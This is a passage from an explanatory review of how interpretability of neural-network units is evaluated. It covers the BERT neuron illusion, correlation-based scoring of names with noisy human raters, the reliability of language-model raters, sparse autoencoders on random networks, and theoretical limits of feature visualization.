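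The choice of inputs can do more damage, because it can mislead people about a unit that nobody hand-picked. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe how this happened to them in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They wanted to know whether single neurons in BERT's final layer have a meaning people can recognize. They represented each sentence by the layer's 768 activations at a marker that stands for the whole sentence, and looked at the sentences that activated each neuron most.

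The first dataset for neuron 221 was 164,246 questions from Quora. The sentences that activated the neuron most were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. A reader would probably conclude that it responds to song titles, or perhaps to a particular way of phrasing a question.

They then ran the same network on 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia. This time the top sentences began with dates and described events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In a third dataset, of sentences from online novels, the top sentences described characters taking a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

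People can see a theme in each of the three sets, so the first of the five claims holds for all of them. The song theme might predict activations on new Quora questions. It fails only on sentences from other sources. The two-choice experiments could not have detected this kind of failure, because their reference and query photographs came from the same collection.

To find out how common the problem is, Bolukbasi and colleagues added a second Wikipedia dataset, for a total of 624,712 sentences, and examined sets of ten. Some sets contained the top sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, some contained the top sentences for a random direction (a mixture of all 768 neurons with random weights), and the rest contained sentences drawn at random. For each set, two annotators noted any topic, wording or form that at least three of the sentences shared.

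| Ten sentences chosen by | Sets | Both found a pattern | Both found none | Annotators split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| A random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| Chance | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

The patterns in the top sentences were also stronger, covering nearly seven of the ten sentences on average, compared with five in the random sets. So the annotators weren't just imagining themes everywhere. But random directions did as well as neurons, even though there is no reason to expect a random mixture of neurons to represent anything. A clear theme in the top sentences is therefore no evidence that the network uses that neuron, rather than any other direction, to represent the theme.

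Across the four datasets, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, based on only 25 neuron sets in total. The patterns included military conflict, school districts, flirtation, very long sentences and Windows 8.

The researchers annotated the sentences themselves. They didn't know whether a set came from a neuron, a random direction or chance, which helped protect the comparison between the three from bias. But they knew which dataset the sentences came from, and someone who expects war history in Wikipedia may find it more easily. Lay raters recruited online might have reported more or fewer patterns.

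### Why almost any direction seems to mean something

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes, and a geographic analogy helps explain the first two. Suppose someone tries to learn what "north" means by visiting a country's ten northernmost villages. They would find that most of the villagers speak German if the country is Italy, and that many live by fishing if it is Norway. Both themes are obvious, but neither is what "north" means.

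The first cause is that datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. Quora questions, Wikipedia sentences and lines from novels produce such different activations that a simple classifier could identify a sentence's dataset with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore differ from one dataset to the next.

In 38% of comparisons between two datasets, the activations of the top ten sentences from each overlapped, so sentences with unrelated themes could activate the neuron about equally strongly. In those cases, activation strength alone could not show which theme was the neuron's true meaning.

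The second cause is that BERT gives similar activations to similar sentences, so the ten sentences furthest out in some direction often lie close together and share a topic. To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared how close the top sentences were to one another with how close they were to their nearest neighbours in the whole dataset. The overlap between the two distributions, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 for directions in which annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 for the rest (p = 0.0004). This supports the explanation, although both scores are low and the difference was significant in only two of the four datasets taken separately.

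A few unusual sentences also appear in the top ten for many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the 1% of Quora questions furthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places. Several of these outliers have nested quotation marks, as do the song questions for neuron 221, so the song theme may come more from odd punctuation than from music. However, the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 1% or even 10% of the questions.

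The third cause is that annotators differ in how often they see patterns. Some found about one pattern for every two directions, and one found 1.6 per direction. At least one of the two annotators saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets. Requiring both to see one lowers the rate to 14%, which is still seven times the 2% in the example of the 20,000 units. At 14%, the network would yield 2,800 coherent sets instead of 400.

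BERT's neurons may still be meaningful, because a neuron's activation can follow a trend that its top-activating sentences alone don't reveal. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for such trends by sorting each dataset's sentences into five equal groups, from the least to the most activating, and counting words. A word's frequency would rise or fall steadily across the five groups by chance only 1.7% of the time. Within a single dataset, it did so for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. The trend held in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, far more than chance would produce. The words that most often showed such a trend included "can", "is" and "god".

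Some directions do have a consistent meaning across datasets, but a list of top sentences is a poor way to find it. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. Their evidence comes from one language model, BERT, and mostly from its last layer, though an informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same problem. The problem could be smaller for SAE latents, which are inactive on most inputs, whereas BERT's neurons have some activation for every sentence.

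### Names that are too broad or too narrow

Even within a single dataset, rating top-activating examples measures only recall, so it can't show whether a name is too broad, such as "animal" for the pet neuron. A larger example lets us compare recall with other scores.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs, of which 200 show animals, 50 show dogs and 10 show poodles. A unit has an activation of 1 for every dog and 0 for everything else. The name "animal" fits all of the unit's top nine photographs, so its recall is perfect.

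Precision reverses the question that recall answers: of the photographs that fit the name, how many activate the unit? For "animal" it is only 50 out of 200. But precision can't detect names that are too narrow, since every poodle activates the unit. Correlation takes both errors into account. If aᵢ is the activation on photograph i and cᵢ is 1 when the name fits and 0 when it doesn't, then

r = mean of (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (σₐ σ_c)

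where ā and c̄ are the averages over all the photographs and σₐ and σ_c are the standard deviations. For "animal", the top of the fraction is 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.04 and the bottom is about 0.087, which gives a correlation of 0.46.

| Name | Recall | Precision | Expected two-choice accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Animal | 100% | 25% | 92% | 0.46 |
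| Poodle | 20% | 100% | 60% | 0.44 |

The two-choice column assumes that a person sees a random photograph that activates the unit and a random one that doesn't, uses the name to choose between them, and guesses when the name doesn't distinguish them. Someone who uses the name "animal" will choose correctly unless the inactive photograph also shows an animal, in which case they guess and are right half the time. A name can therefore score 92% on a prediction task even if it covers four times as many photographs as it should.

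Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests for ways of scoring a name. Both start with the correct labels for a concept, which record the inputs it fits. One test deletes half of these labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow, and the other adds wrong labels, which makes it too broad. A reliable score should drop both times. Only five of the 18 scores they tried passed, including correlation. Recall failed, and so did the statistic that two-choice accuracy roughly corresponds to. They consider passing a minimum requirement, so it doesn't prove that a score is good.

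Correlation also failed when the researchers calculated it from a mixture of top-activating and random inputs, a common shortcut in studies of language models. For example, if the dog unit's 50 top photographs are mixed with 50 random ones, about ten of the random ones will show animals. The correlation for "animal" is then about 0.86 instead of 0.46, because the mixture leaves out most of the animals that don't activate the unit.

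For SAE latents, the research group EleutherAI mixes activating texts from different tenths of the activation range with twenty random texts that don't activate the latent. This sample also covers weaker activations, but the texts are not in their natural proportions, so if a name is slightly too broad, the few texts that would reveal the error may be missing.

### Scoring a name on ordinary inputs

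Having people label a whole dataset is expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen et al.) estimates that checking one name for a neuron against 50,000 photographs costs about $600, and that a study of a few thousand neurons could cost close to a million dollars. A small random sample isn't enough for rare concepts. If a concept appears in one photograph out of a thousand, a sample of 180 will usually contain no example of it.

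Their first remedy is importance sampling, which means showing raters the most informative photographs more often and correcting for it afterwards. A photograph is informative if both its activation and its label are far from average. Since the labels are what the study is meant to find out, SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, guesses them in advance. The probability of drawing photograph x is

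q(x) = 0.8 × q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 × p(x)

where q_SigLIP favours the photographs that look informative given SigLIP's guesses, and p gives every photograph the same chance. Each drawn photograph then counts with a weight of p(x)/q(x). If SigLIP's part of the formula makes a photograph 50 times as likely as average, its total chance is about 40 times the average, so it counts for one fortieth. If SigLIP considers a photograph useless, it still has a fifth of the usual chance and counts five times when drawn. This keeps SigLIP's mistakes from biasing the result, though they do make it less precise. The method needs about 13 times fewer photographs for the same accuracy.

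### Rare concepts and careless raters

Raters also make mistakes. Oikarinen's team estimates that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk give the wrong answer about 23% of the time when asked whether a concept is present in a photograph. These errors do little harm when half of the photographs show the concept, but serious harm when the concept is rare.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 photographs show an ibex. A worker with a 23% error rate marks 77 of the 100 photographs with an ibex and 2,277 of the 9,900 without one, so only about 3% of the marked photographs show an ibex. A majority vote of three workers lowers the error rate to about 13%, but still only about 6% of the photographs they mark show an ibex.

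Such noise can cancel the advantage of using correlation. If one worker with a 23% error rate labels the 1,000 photographs from the dog example, the correlation for "dog" falls from 1 to about 0.27, and the one for "animal" falls from 0.46 to about 0.21. The correct name, "dog", still scores higher, but the gap is so narrow that a small sample could easily reverse the order.

This problem barely affects studies that rate only top-activating examples, because the concept is common among those examples. That may be partly why their results look cleaner.

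Oikarinen's team deals with the noise by working out how probable it is that the concept is really there, given the votes. Before seeing any votes, the probability is π, and each worker errs at a rate of η. If k of m workers say yes, Bayes' rule gives

P(present) = π(1−η)ᵏ ηᵐ⁻ᵏ / [π(1−η)ᵏ ηᵐ⁻ᵏ + (1−π)ηᵏ(1−η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ]

The starting probability π can be the same for every photograph or come from SigLIP. With η = 0.23, three yes votes raise a photograph's probability from 1% to about 27%, or from 50% to 97%. A majority vote would treat both photographs alike. Pooling the votes this way cuts the number of ratings needed per photograph to about a third.

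The formula assumes that workers err independently and equally often on all photographs, which can't be quite true. For example, three workers might all mistake a mountain goat for an ibex for the same reason. However, a version that allowed some photographs to be harder than others did slightly worse in tests.

Better raters would also help. On the photographs the team used to check its methods, workers agreed with a kappa of about 0.40, while three of the researchers reached 0.77 on a sample for the same neurons. Most of the workers' disagreement therefore probably came from the workers themselves rather than ambiguous photographs.

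### How well the names did

Together, the two techniques cut the cost of a study about 40-fold, from roughly $90,000 to $2,160. The $2,160 paid for an evaluation of 100 randomly chosen neurons in each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Five automatic methods had each named every neuron, giving 1,000 names to check. Three workers judged each name on 180 photographs, for a total of $2.16 per name.

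The best method, Linear Explanations, reached an average correlation of only about 0.2. Squaring that shows that a name accounts for about 4% of the variation in activation. Noisy labels are probably not the main reason for the low correlation, because the same method scored only 0.24 on ResNet-50 and 0.30 on the transformer when SigLIP did all the labelling without human raters.

Oikarinen and his co-authors think Linear Explanations did best because it was the only one of the five methods designed to explain the whole range of activations. Two newer methods based on language models, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, did no better than simpler ones. They concentrate on the top-activating images, so the names they gave neurons were often too specific, and the quality of those names varied more from neuron to neuron. We would expect these results if methods improve at whatever their designers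 measure.

The ranking is less certain than it looks. The winning version of Linear Explanations uses SigLIP to find its names, and SigLIP also supplied the starting probabilities for pooling the votes. If SigLIP wrongly detects an ibex, the same error could produce the name and help confirm it. When every photograph had the same starting probability, Linear Explanations still came first on both networks, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer significant on either.

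The averages are low, but individual neurons differ widely. In the transformer, several neurons had names with correlations above 0.5, including one that seems to respond only to ibexes and mountain goats. None of the ResNet-50 neurons scored very high, and one of them responds to both trains and invertebrates, which no single short name could cover.

Some of the shortfall arises because a name is either right or wrong for a photograph, while activations vary by degree. A unit that responds strongly to some dogs, weakly to others and never to anything else would have a correlation below 1 with "dog", although most people would consider the name correct. Using several concepts with different weights raised the scores to between 0.35 and 0.38 in the automatic evaluation, but the resulting names are harder for people to understand and take more work to check.

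Correlation also depends on the dataset, so it doesn't prevent the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found. All the photographs in this study came from ImageNet, which both networks were trained on. A name that fits the whole of ImageNet could still fail on hospital or satellite photographs, just as the song theme failed on Wikipedia. Checking each name on such photographs would cost about another $2.

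## Machine raters and controls with random networks

Even at $2.16 per name, human checks are too expensive for SAEs. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a single layer of a small language model. Checking one name per latent at that price would cost about $159,000, and the model has 26 layers. Prediction tasks cost even more per unit. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* reports a cost of $12,000 for the comparison of nine networks, which covered 767 units. Most researchers who evaluate SAEs therefore use machine raters, usually language models.

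### How a language model rates a unit

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to Bills and colleagues (2023), who had a language model describe a neuron and then simulate its activations from the description alone. They scored how closely the simulated activations matched the real ones.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, print the instructions for a typical current version:

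1. One model, the explainer, reads 15 texts that activate a latent. The activating words are marked, with the activation next to each. The explainer summarizes in at most 30 words what the latent responds to.
2. A second model, the judge, reads the description and 15 new texts, and lists the texts in which it expects the latent to be active.
3. The score is the share of texts that the judge gets right.

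In their example, the latent responds to words such as "round", "circular" and "cylindrical". Six of the 15 new texts contain such a word, but one is about the "eleventh round" of a sports series. The description mentions only shapes, so a careful judge would leave this text out and lose a point if the latent responds to "round" in every sense.

Other versions change the judge's task. In detection, the judge decides which texts activate the latent. In fuzzing, the judge sees texts with some words marked and decides whether those are the words that activate the latent. In simulation, the original and most expensive method, the judge predicts an activation for every token.

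All of these have a right answer, so a machine score is closer to a human prediction task than to a coherence rating. It tests the third of the five claims, prediction of activation, and requires a verbal description that works, which the two-choice task does not. But the test texts usually mix activating texts with random ones, so a name that is somewhat too broad, such as "animal" for the dog unit, can still score well.

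### Do machines agree with people?

Jin and colleagues had three people do both steps for 30 latents, using the same texts as the models. Each person made 450 predictions, and on average 97.3% matched those of the judge, GPT-5-mini. Agreement remains high after correcting for chance. If six texts in 15 fit, as in the example, two raters choosing at random would agree 52% of the time, so a match of 97.3% gives a kappa of about 0.94.

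Human and machine scores for whole latents agreed less well, with a correlation that averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 depending on the person. Raters who agree on nearly every text can still disagree about which latents are best, because 2.7% of 450 predictions is about 12 disagreements, enough to reorder 30 latents with similar scores. A correlation of 0.74 from 30 latents is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.87. So GPT-5-mini seems to be a good substitute for a person deciding whether a text fits a description, but there is less evidence that its scores identify the latents people understand best.

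*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) adapted simulation to pictures. The researchers divided each picture into 16 squares and had a captioning model describe every square. A language model, Gemma, read the captions along with the latent's activations, wrote a description of the latent, and used it to predict the activations in ten new pictures, five that strongly activated the latent and five random ones. When the researchers shuffled the captions, the average score fell from 0.35 to about zero, so Gemma's predictions depended on what was in the squares.

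People then did the same task for two latents, one that responds to branches and one that responds to water, but saw the pictures instead of captions. Over 14 pictures, human and machine scores correlated at 0.62, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The correlation is across pictures rather than latents, so it can't show whether the same latents are easy for both Gemma and people to interpret.

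Chiaburu and colleagues started with 21 participants but dropped five whose descriptions of both latents were missing or very vague, such as "I don't know". Because the study tested whether people can understand a latent, those responses are a result, and leaving them out makes the latents look clearer than they were. Most of the other 16 named branches and water on their own, which is some evidence for the second claim, that people name the theme alike.

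Gemma predicted the activations better than the participants did, with 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also reports that its computed measures of concept clarity and similarity often outperformed the people in its user studies. A rater that detects more than people do is an advantage for researchers who want to know what a unit responds to, but its scores will be too high if they want to know whether people can understand the unit.

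Some machine raters for pictures also work without words. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features* describes a program that does the two-choice task by picking the query image most similar to any of the nine references. In the early layers of a network, it predicted people's choices moderately well, scoring up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. It did worse in later layers, perhaps because pictures there more often share a kind of object than a colour or texture. The 2024 measure by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, which correlates at 0.80 with people's scores, is the strongest evidence so far that a machine can stand in for people on this task.

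Zimmermann and colleagues published their participants' answers partly so that others could build machine raters, and suggested that a good one could help train more interpretable networks. But a network trained to score well with a machine rater may learn to exploit the rater's mistakes, so people would have to check the result again.

Machines and people may agree more easily about methods than about single units. In a blinded pilot study from *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two language models rated feature visualizations that three methods produced for 100 latents. The people and both models gave the highest scores to the same method.

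### How far the set-up moves the scores

A machine rater's scores can also shift when researchers change the set-up. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 latents from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and varied one part of the procedure at a time. The table gives the intraclass correlations, first for Pythia and then for Apertus. A value near 1 means that each latent keeps nearly the same score when that part changes.

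| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The random draw of example texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| The collection the texts come from | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| The model that writes the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| The wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Rewording a description changes its simulation and detection scores little, as one would hope. But a new random draw of texts from the same collection changes the scores almost completely. For both methods, the ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random lists of ten out of 250 would, and such lists share 0.4 latents on average.

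Some of the instability between collections may be real, since a latent can respond to something in Wikipedia text and never activate on computer code. But the scores also changed a lot between two similar collections of web text. Researchers often use these scores to compare SAE designs, yet the design accounted for at most 11% of the variation.

Averages over many latents are much steadier than scores for individual latents. For Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four collections. Machine scores are therefore safer for describing a whole SAE than for choosing individual latents, although small differences between SAEs can still come from the set-up.

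In the study by Jin and colleagues, people and machine saw the same texts, so the correlation of 0.74 leaves out the largest source of noise, which is variation between texts. If a latent's detection score has a reliability of 0.18, its correlation with anything measured on other texts can't be much above 0.42, the square root of 0.18.

Different measures of interpretability are also rarely strongly correlated. Chiaburu and colleagues calculated seven common measures, including how well the SAE reconstructs the activations, how many latents are active at once, and Gemma's score, for 27 combinations of SAE design, image network and dataset. Only three of the 21 pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of those correlations were in the opposite direction to what the researchers expected.

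One of the seven, the monosemanticity score, measures whether the pictures that activate a latent resemble one another. On one dataset of bird photographs, Gemma's score was higher for SAE latents than for the network's original neurons (0.35 against 0.28), but the monosemanticity score was higher for the neurons (0.060 against 0.050).

Part of this conflict may come from the formula. For n pictures, the version in the paper is

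MS = [1 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ aᵢ aⱼ sᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs of different pictures i and j

where aᵢ is the latent's activation on picture i, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity of the two pictures. The formula divides by the number of all pairs, including those in which the latent is inactive. A latent that is active on one picture in a hundred therefore can't score above about 0.0001, even if those pictures are identical. The purpose of an SAE is to find latents that are rarely active, so this measure penalizes it for succeeding.

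The correlations also compare averages for whole SAEs, so they don't show how well the measures agree about individual latents. But they are a good reason not to treat any one measure as the definitive measure of an SAE's interpretability.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Machine raters are cheap enough for random controls, in which researchers run the same evaluation on something that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues did this with language models from the Pythia family, choosing models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and then transforms these lists layer by layer. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

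- the trained model
- the model before training, with its initial random weights
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- the trained model with noise as its input, so that a token gets a new random embedding every time it occurs

They drew 100 latents at random from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and judged them, mainly by fuzzing.

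In the largest model, latents from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained one. Only the version with noise as input scored close to chance. The random networks scored worse in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. This agrees with earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, who found that machine scores separated random from trained networks well when the network had only one layer. Heap and colleagues suspect that larger SAEs have more specific latents, which are easier to describe.

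Heap and colleagues' main measure, fuzzing, is also the one that van der Ben and colleagues consider unreliable under every change. That probably doesn't explain the result, because Heap and colleagues compare averages over 100 latents, detection gave similar results, and a meaningless score would not have separated the noise version from the others. But an unreliable judge can make a real difference look smaller, so the trained network's advantage may be larger than the scores suggest.

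How can a network that has learned nothing have interpretable latents? The most natural reply is that the structure is in the text and that random weights don't destroy it. Suppose the input x is a sum of a few directions out of many, plus some noise ε:

x = Dz + ε

The columns of D are the directions, and z is a list, mostly zeros, of how strongly each is present. A layer that multiplies x by random weights W produces

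Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The directions are now WD instead of D, but z is the same, so an SAE trained on Wx can still detect which directions are present. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. In small experiments with artificial data, Heap and colleagues found signs that these steps preserve the structure and may even make it easier for an SAE to detect. They leave open which effect explains their main result.

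An untrained Pythia model, for example, always gives the word "trainers" the same embedding, and one of the model's latents responds to the word whether the text is about coaches, training simulators or running shoes. A description that mentions "trainers" would therefore correctly predict the latent's activation on new texts. The version with noise as its input scores badly because "trainers" no longer has a fixed embedding.

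The third claim can therefore be true of a unit in a network that has learned nothing, so a high score doesn't show that training taught the network the concept or that the network uses it. To test for use, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) scores a machine-written description of a weight by whether it identifies where in new text removing that weight changes the model's predictions.

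A chess study supports the reply about structure in the text. Karvonen and colleagues found SAEs considerably better at extracting meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. A rare word usually has a particular meaning, but a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, isn't necessarily rare.

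### One word or many

Heap and colleagues expected latents from random networks to be simpler than those from trained ones, even when the scores were the same. To test this, they measured whether a latent responds to one token or to many. They took each latent's top-activating examples, added up its activation on every distinct token t, and divided by the total to get a share pₜ. The entropy of these shares is

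H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

The entropy is in bits if the logarithm has base 2. A latent that responds only to "trainers" has an entropy of 0. One that responds equally to "round", "circular", "rounded" and "cylindrical" has an entropy of 2, and one that responds equally to 32 tokens has an entropy of 5.

In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as one would expect if later layers represent more general ideas. In the random models, it was lower and did not rise in the same way. The random networks' latents also tended to score worse the more tokens they responded to. Only the trained model had latents, such as one for round shapes, that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well. An average score does not show this difference because a latent for a single word is easy to describe.

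Entropy alone doesn't measure how abstract a latent is. It was consistently high for the version given noise as input, where the latents had no describable meaning. It can also be too low. A latent that responds to "bank" only in text about rivers has an entropy of 0, although the network must use context to tell the word's meanings apart. High entropy combined with a good score is the useful sign of learning, but it would still miss the "bank" latent.

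### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained network and made parts of the SAE random instead. An SAE's encoder determines when each latent is active, and its decoder contains the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. They restricted the training in three ways:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions stay random and the encoder learns to use them.
- With a frozen encoder, random numbers fix what each latent responds to, and only the decoder and the activation threshold can adapt.
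- With a soft-frozen decoder, the encoder learns freely, and each direction can move a limited distance from its random start. Its cosine similarity with the start, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle, must stay at 0.8 or above.

These SAEs were trained on Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. For each of 200 latents per SAE, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description and predicted which of 100 texts would activate the latent. Half of the texts activated it. GPT-4o-mini was right 90% of the time for a normal SAE and 87% for the soft-frozen one (88% in the detailed results).

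The 87% comes from an SAE that still learns a great deal, so it doesn't show that random latents are almost as interpretable as learned ones. The test depends only on which texts activate a latent, and the SAE's unrestricted encoder determines that.

A decoder direction can also change more than a similarity of 0.8 to its random start suggests. It can combine 0.8 of that start with 0.6 of a learned direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. It can then have a similarity of about 0.6 with a direction the network uses, whereas two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the permitted directions almost certainly don't include any given feature of the network, but partial matches remain possible.

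The frozen encoder is a better control for ratings because chance determines what each latent responds to. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, far fewer than one would expect if learning made no difference. That is still a lot of describable latents for random directions, and it is consistent with the patterns annotators saw in random directions of BERT.

On other measures, the partly random SAEs did slightly worse than the normal ones. Across several layers and models, the normal SAEs were significantly better at rebuilding the activations in all 30 comparisons, at isolating a concept in a single latent in 21 of 30, and at supporting targeted edits of the model's answers in 20 of 30. Each comparison used only three training runs per SAE, so it could have missed some real differences. The interpretability scores came from a single run. Korznikov and colleagues present their results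 as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict on SAEs, and the evidence supports that narrower conclusion.

### A synthetic test with known features

For real networks, nobody has a list of the true features to compare with an SAE's latents. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also made artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation summed about 20 of these directions at varying strengths. They trained four SAE designs on these activations, each with 3,200 latents and set to use about 20 at a time, so both settings matched the numbers used to make the data.

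In the simpler setting, all the directions were equally common. Three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance in the data but found almost none of the directions. Only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a BatchTopK latent with a similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions. It keeps a fixed number of latents active for every input, which Korznikov and colleagues think allows fewer alternative solutions.

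In the more realistic setting, some directions appeared in one in 16 activations and others in one in about 300,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variance. The same three designs recovered 7% to 9% of the directions and TopK recovered 43%, almost all of them among the most common.

These percentages give very rare directions the same weight as common ones. An SAE that found exactly the most common 8% of directions would cover about 55% of all occurrences in the data, and one that found the most common 43% would cover about 99%. TopK's result is therefore better than it sounds for describing typical activations, though someone looking for a rare but important feature would still probably miss it.

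TopK's advantage did not carry over to the real language model, where partly random versions of TopK again came close to the normal version. The artificial directions also have no meaning, so neither people nor machines could rate them. The test shows that an SAE can rebuild activations well without finding the directions that produced them.

### Would people rate random latents highly?

Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. measured interpretability with machine raters, so their scores don't show how people would have rated the same latents. Still, it seems fairly clear that people would find many of the latents from random networks coherent, because they would notice when every text in a set contains the same highlighted word, such as "trainers".

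People might even rate some of these latents higher than the machine did. One latent from a random network responded to the letters "lat" in a *Los Angeles Times* web address, in "superlativeness" and in the surname "Dovlatov". The explainer's description was nouns and adjectives "found in various contexts", which is nearly useless for prediction. A person looking at the highlights would probably see the three letters immediately. Newer language models would probably detect them too, which would raise the random networks' scores further.

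The size of the gap between trained and random networks depends on the question raters answer, so a gap measured with one question doesn't apply to another. "lat" deserves a 5 if raters score how clear the theme is, but a 1 if they score whether the highlighted parts have a consistent meaning, as in one of the text studies, because a newspaper, an adverb-like noun and a surname have no meaning in common. Asking about meaning would favour trained networks more, but it still wouldn't exclude latents for "papers" or "tasks", which also came from random networks.

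It is harder to say what people would see in random image networks. Images aren't made of words with fixed embeddings, so a random network has no ready-made representation of "dog" to pass on, though it may well preserve colours and simple textures. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* reports that even in untrained networks, an algorithm can find directions whose top-activating images are more alike, by an automatic measure, than those of single neurons. This doesn't show how either would compare with a trained network.

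Korznikov and colleagues informally inspected photographs that activated latents in trained and completely random SAEs on CLIP, a network that matches images with text. They included photographs at several levels of activation, not just the strongest. In two of the four layers, some trained latents showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but in the other two, many trained latents remained ambiguous. Researchers could turn this inspection into a proper rating study by mixing the two kinds of latent and hiding which was which.

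## What a picture of the strongest response can prove in theory

Suppose a picture is a single pixel whose brightness x runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One unit's activation is x and another's is x¹⁰. Both activations are 0 on black and reach their maximum of 1 on white, so a perfect feature visualization of either unit is a white pixel. The two units differ at every brightness in between. At 0.8, for example, the first unit's activation is 0.8 and the second's is about 0.11. Someone who has seen only the white pixel can't tell whether a light grey one will activate the unit strongly or hardly at all.

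Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, worked out how far this problem extends to real units and real pictures.

### What the viewer knows and has to predict

They treat a unit as a function f that turns every possible picture into a number between 0 and 1. They also assume that feature visualization works perfectly and gives the viewer

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

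which is the picture that activates the unit least, the picture that activates it most, and the two activations. This is generous, since real methods only approximate the two pictures.

A decoder is any rule that takes these four things and returns a predicted activation for every possible picture. It can be a formula, a program or a person, because the proofs don't depend on how it works. Geirhos and colleagues ask whether a decoder can predict activations exactly, whether it can predict them within a small error, and whether it can at least tell if an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

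One decoder requires no skill. It ignores the pictures and always predicts the value halfway between f_min and f_max, so it is never wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem is that no decoder can guarantee anything better. For every decoder D and every function f in a given family, the family contains a function f′ with the same visualization, Φ(f′) = Φ(f), for which

largest error of D on f′ ≥ (f_max − f_min) / 2

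This holds for the family of all functions, for neural networks, for trained neural networks, and for two simpler families in the table below.

The proof needs only two functions. Suppose the minimum is 0, at a brightness of 0.2, and the maximum is 1, at 0.8. The first function stays at 0 until 0.5, then climbs to 1 at 0.8 and stays there. The second stays at 0 until 0.2, then climbs to 1 at 0.5 and stays there. Their visualizations are the same, so the decoder has to make the same prediction for both. But at a brightness of 0.5, the first function is 0 and the second is 1, so any prediction is off by at least 0.5 for one of them. For the same reason, the decoder can't reliably tell whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

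The result covers neural networks because both functions are piecewise linear, and a large enough network can compute any such function exactly. To extend it to trained networks, Geirhos and colleagues construct training data that each function fits as well as possible. This data need not resemble photographs.

The theorem concerns only a decoder's largest error, so the decoder could still be right about most pictures. But among neural networks in general, one network could stay at its minimum except for a narrow spike at x_max, while another stays at its maximum except for a narrow dip at x_min. Any decoder would be badly wrong about at least one of them on a large share of pictures.

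### Knowing more about the unit

A viewer who already knows something about the unit can rule out some functions. This helps less than one might expect.

| What the viewer knows about the unit | Reliable prediction from the visualization? |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it belongs to a neural network | No |
| Its activation can change only so fast as the picture changes | Only whether it is closer to the maximum or minimum, and only if the limit is strict |
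| It consists of straight pieces | No |
| It never falls as pixels get brighter, or never rises | No |
| It is convex (it never bulges above a straight line between two of its points) | No, though the proven error is a quarter of the range instead of half |
| It is linear, with two or more pixels | Not in general |
| It is linear, with one pixel | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes |

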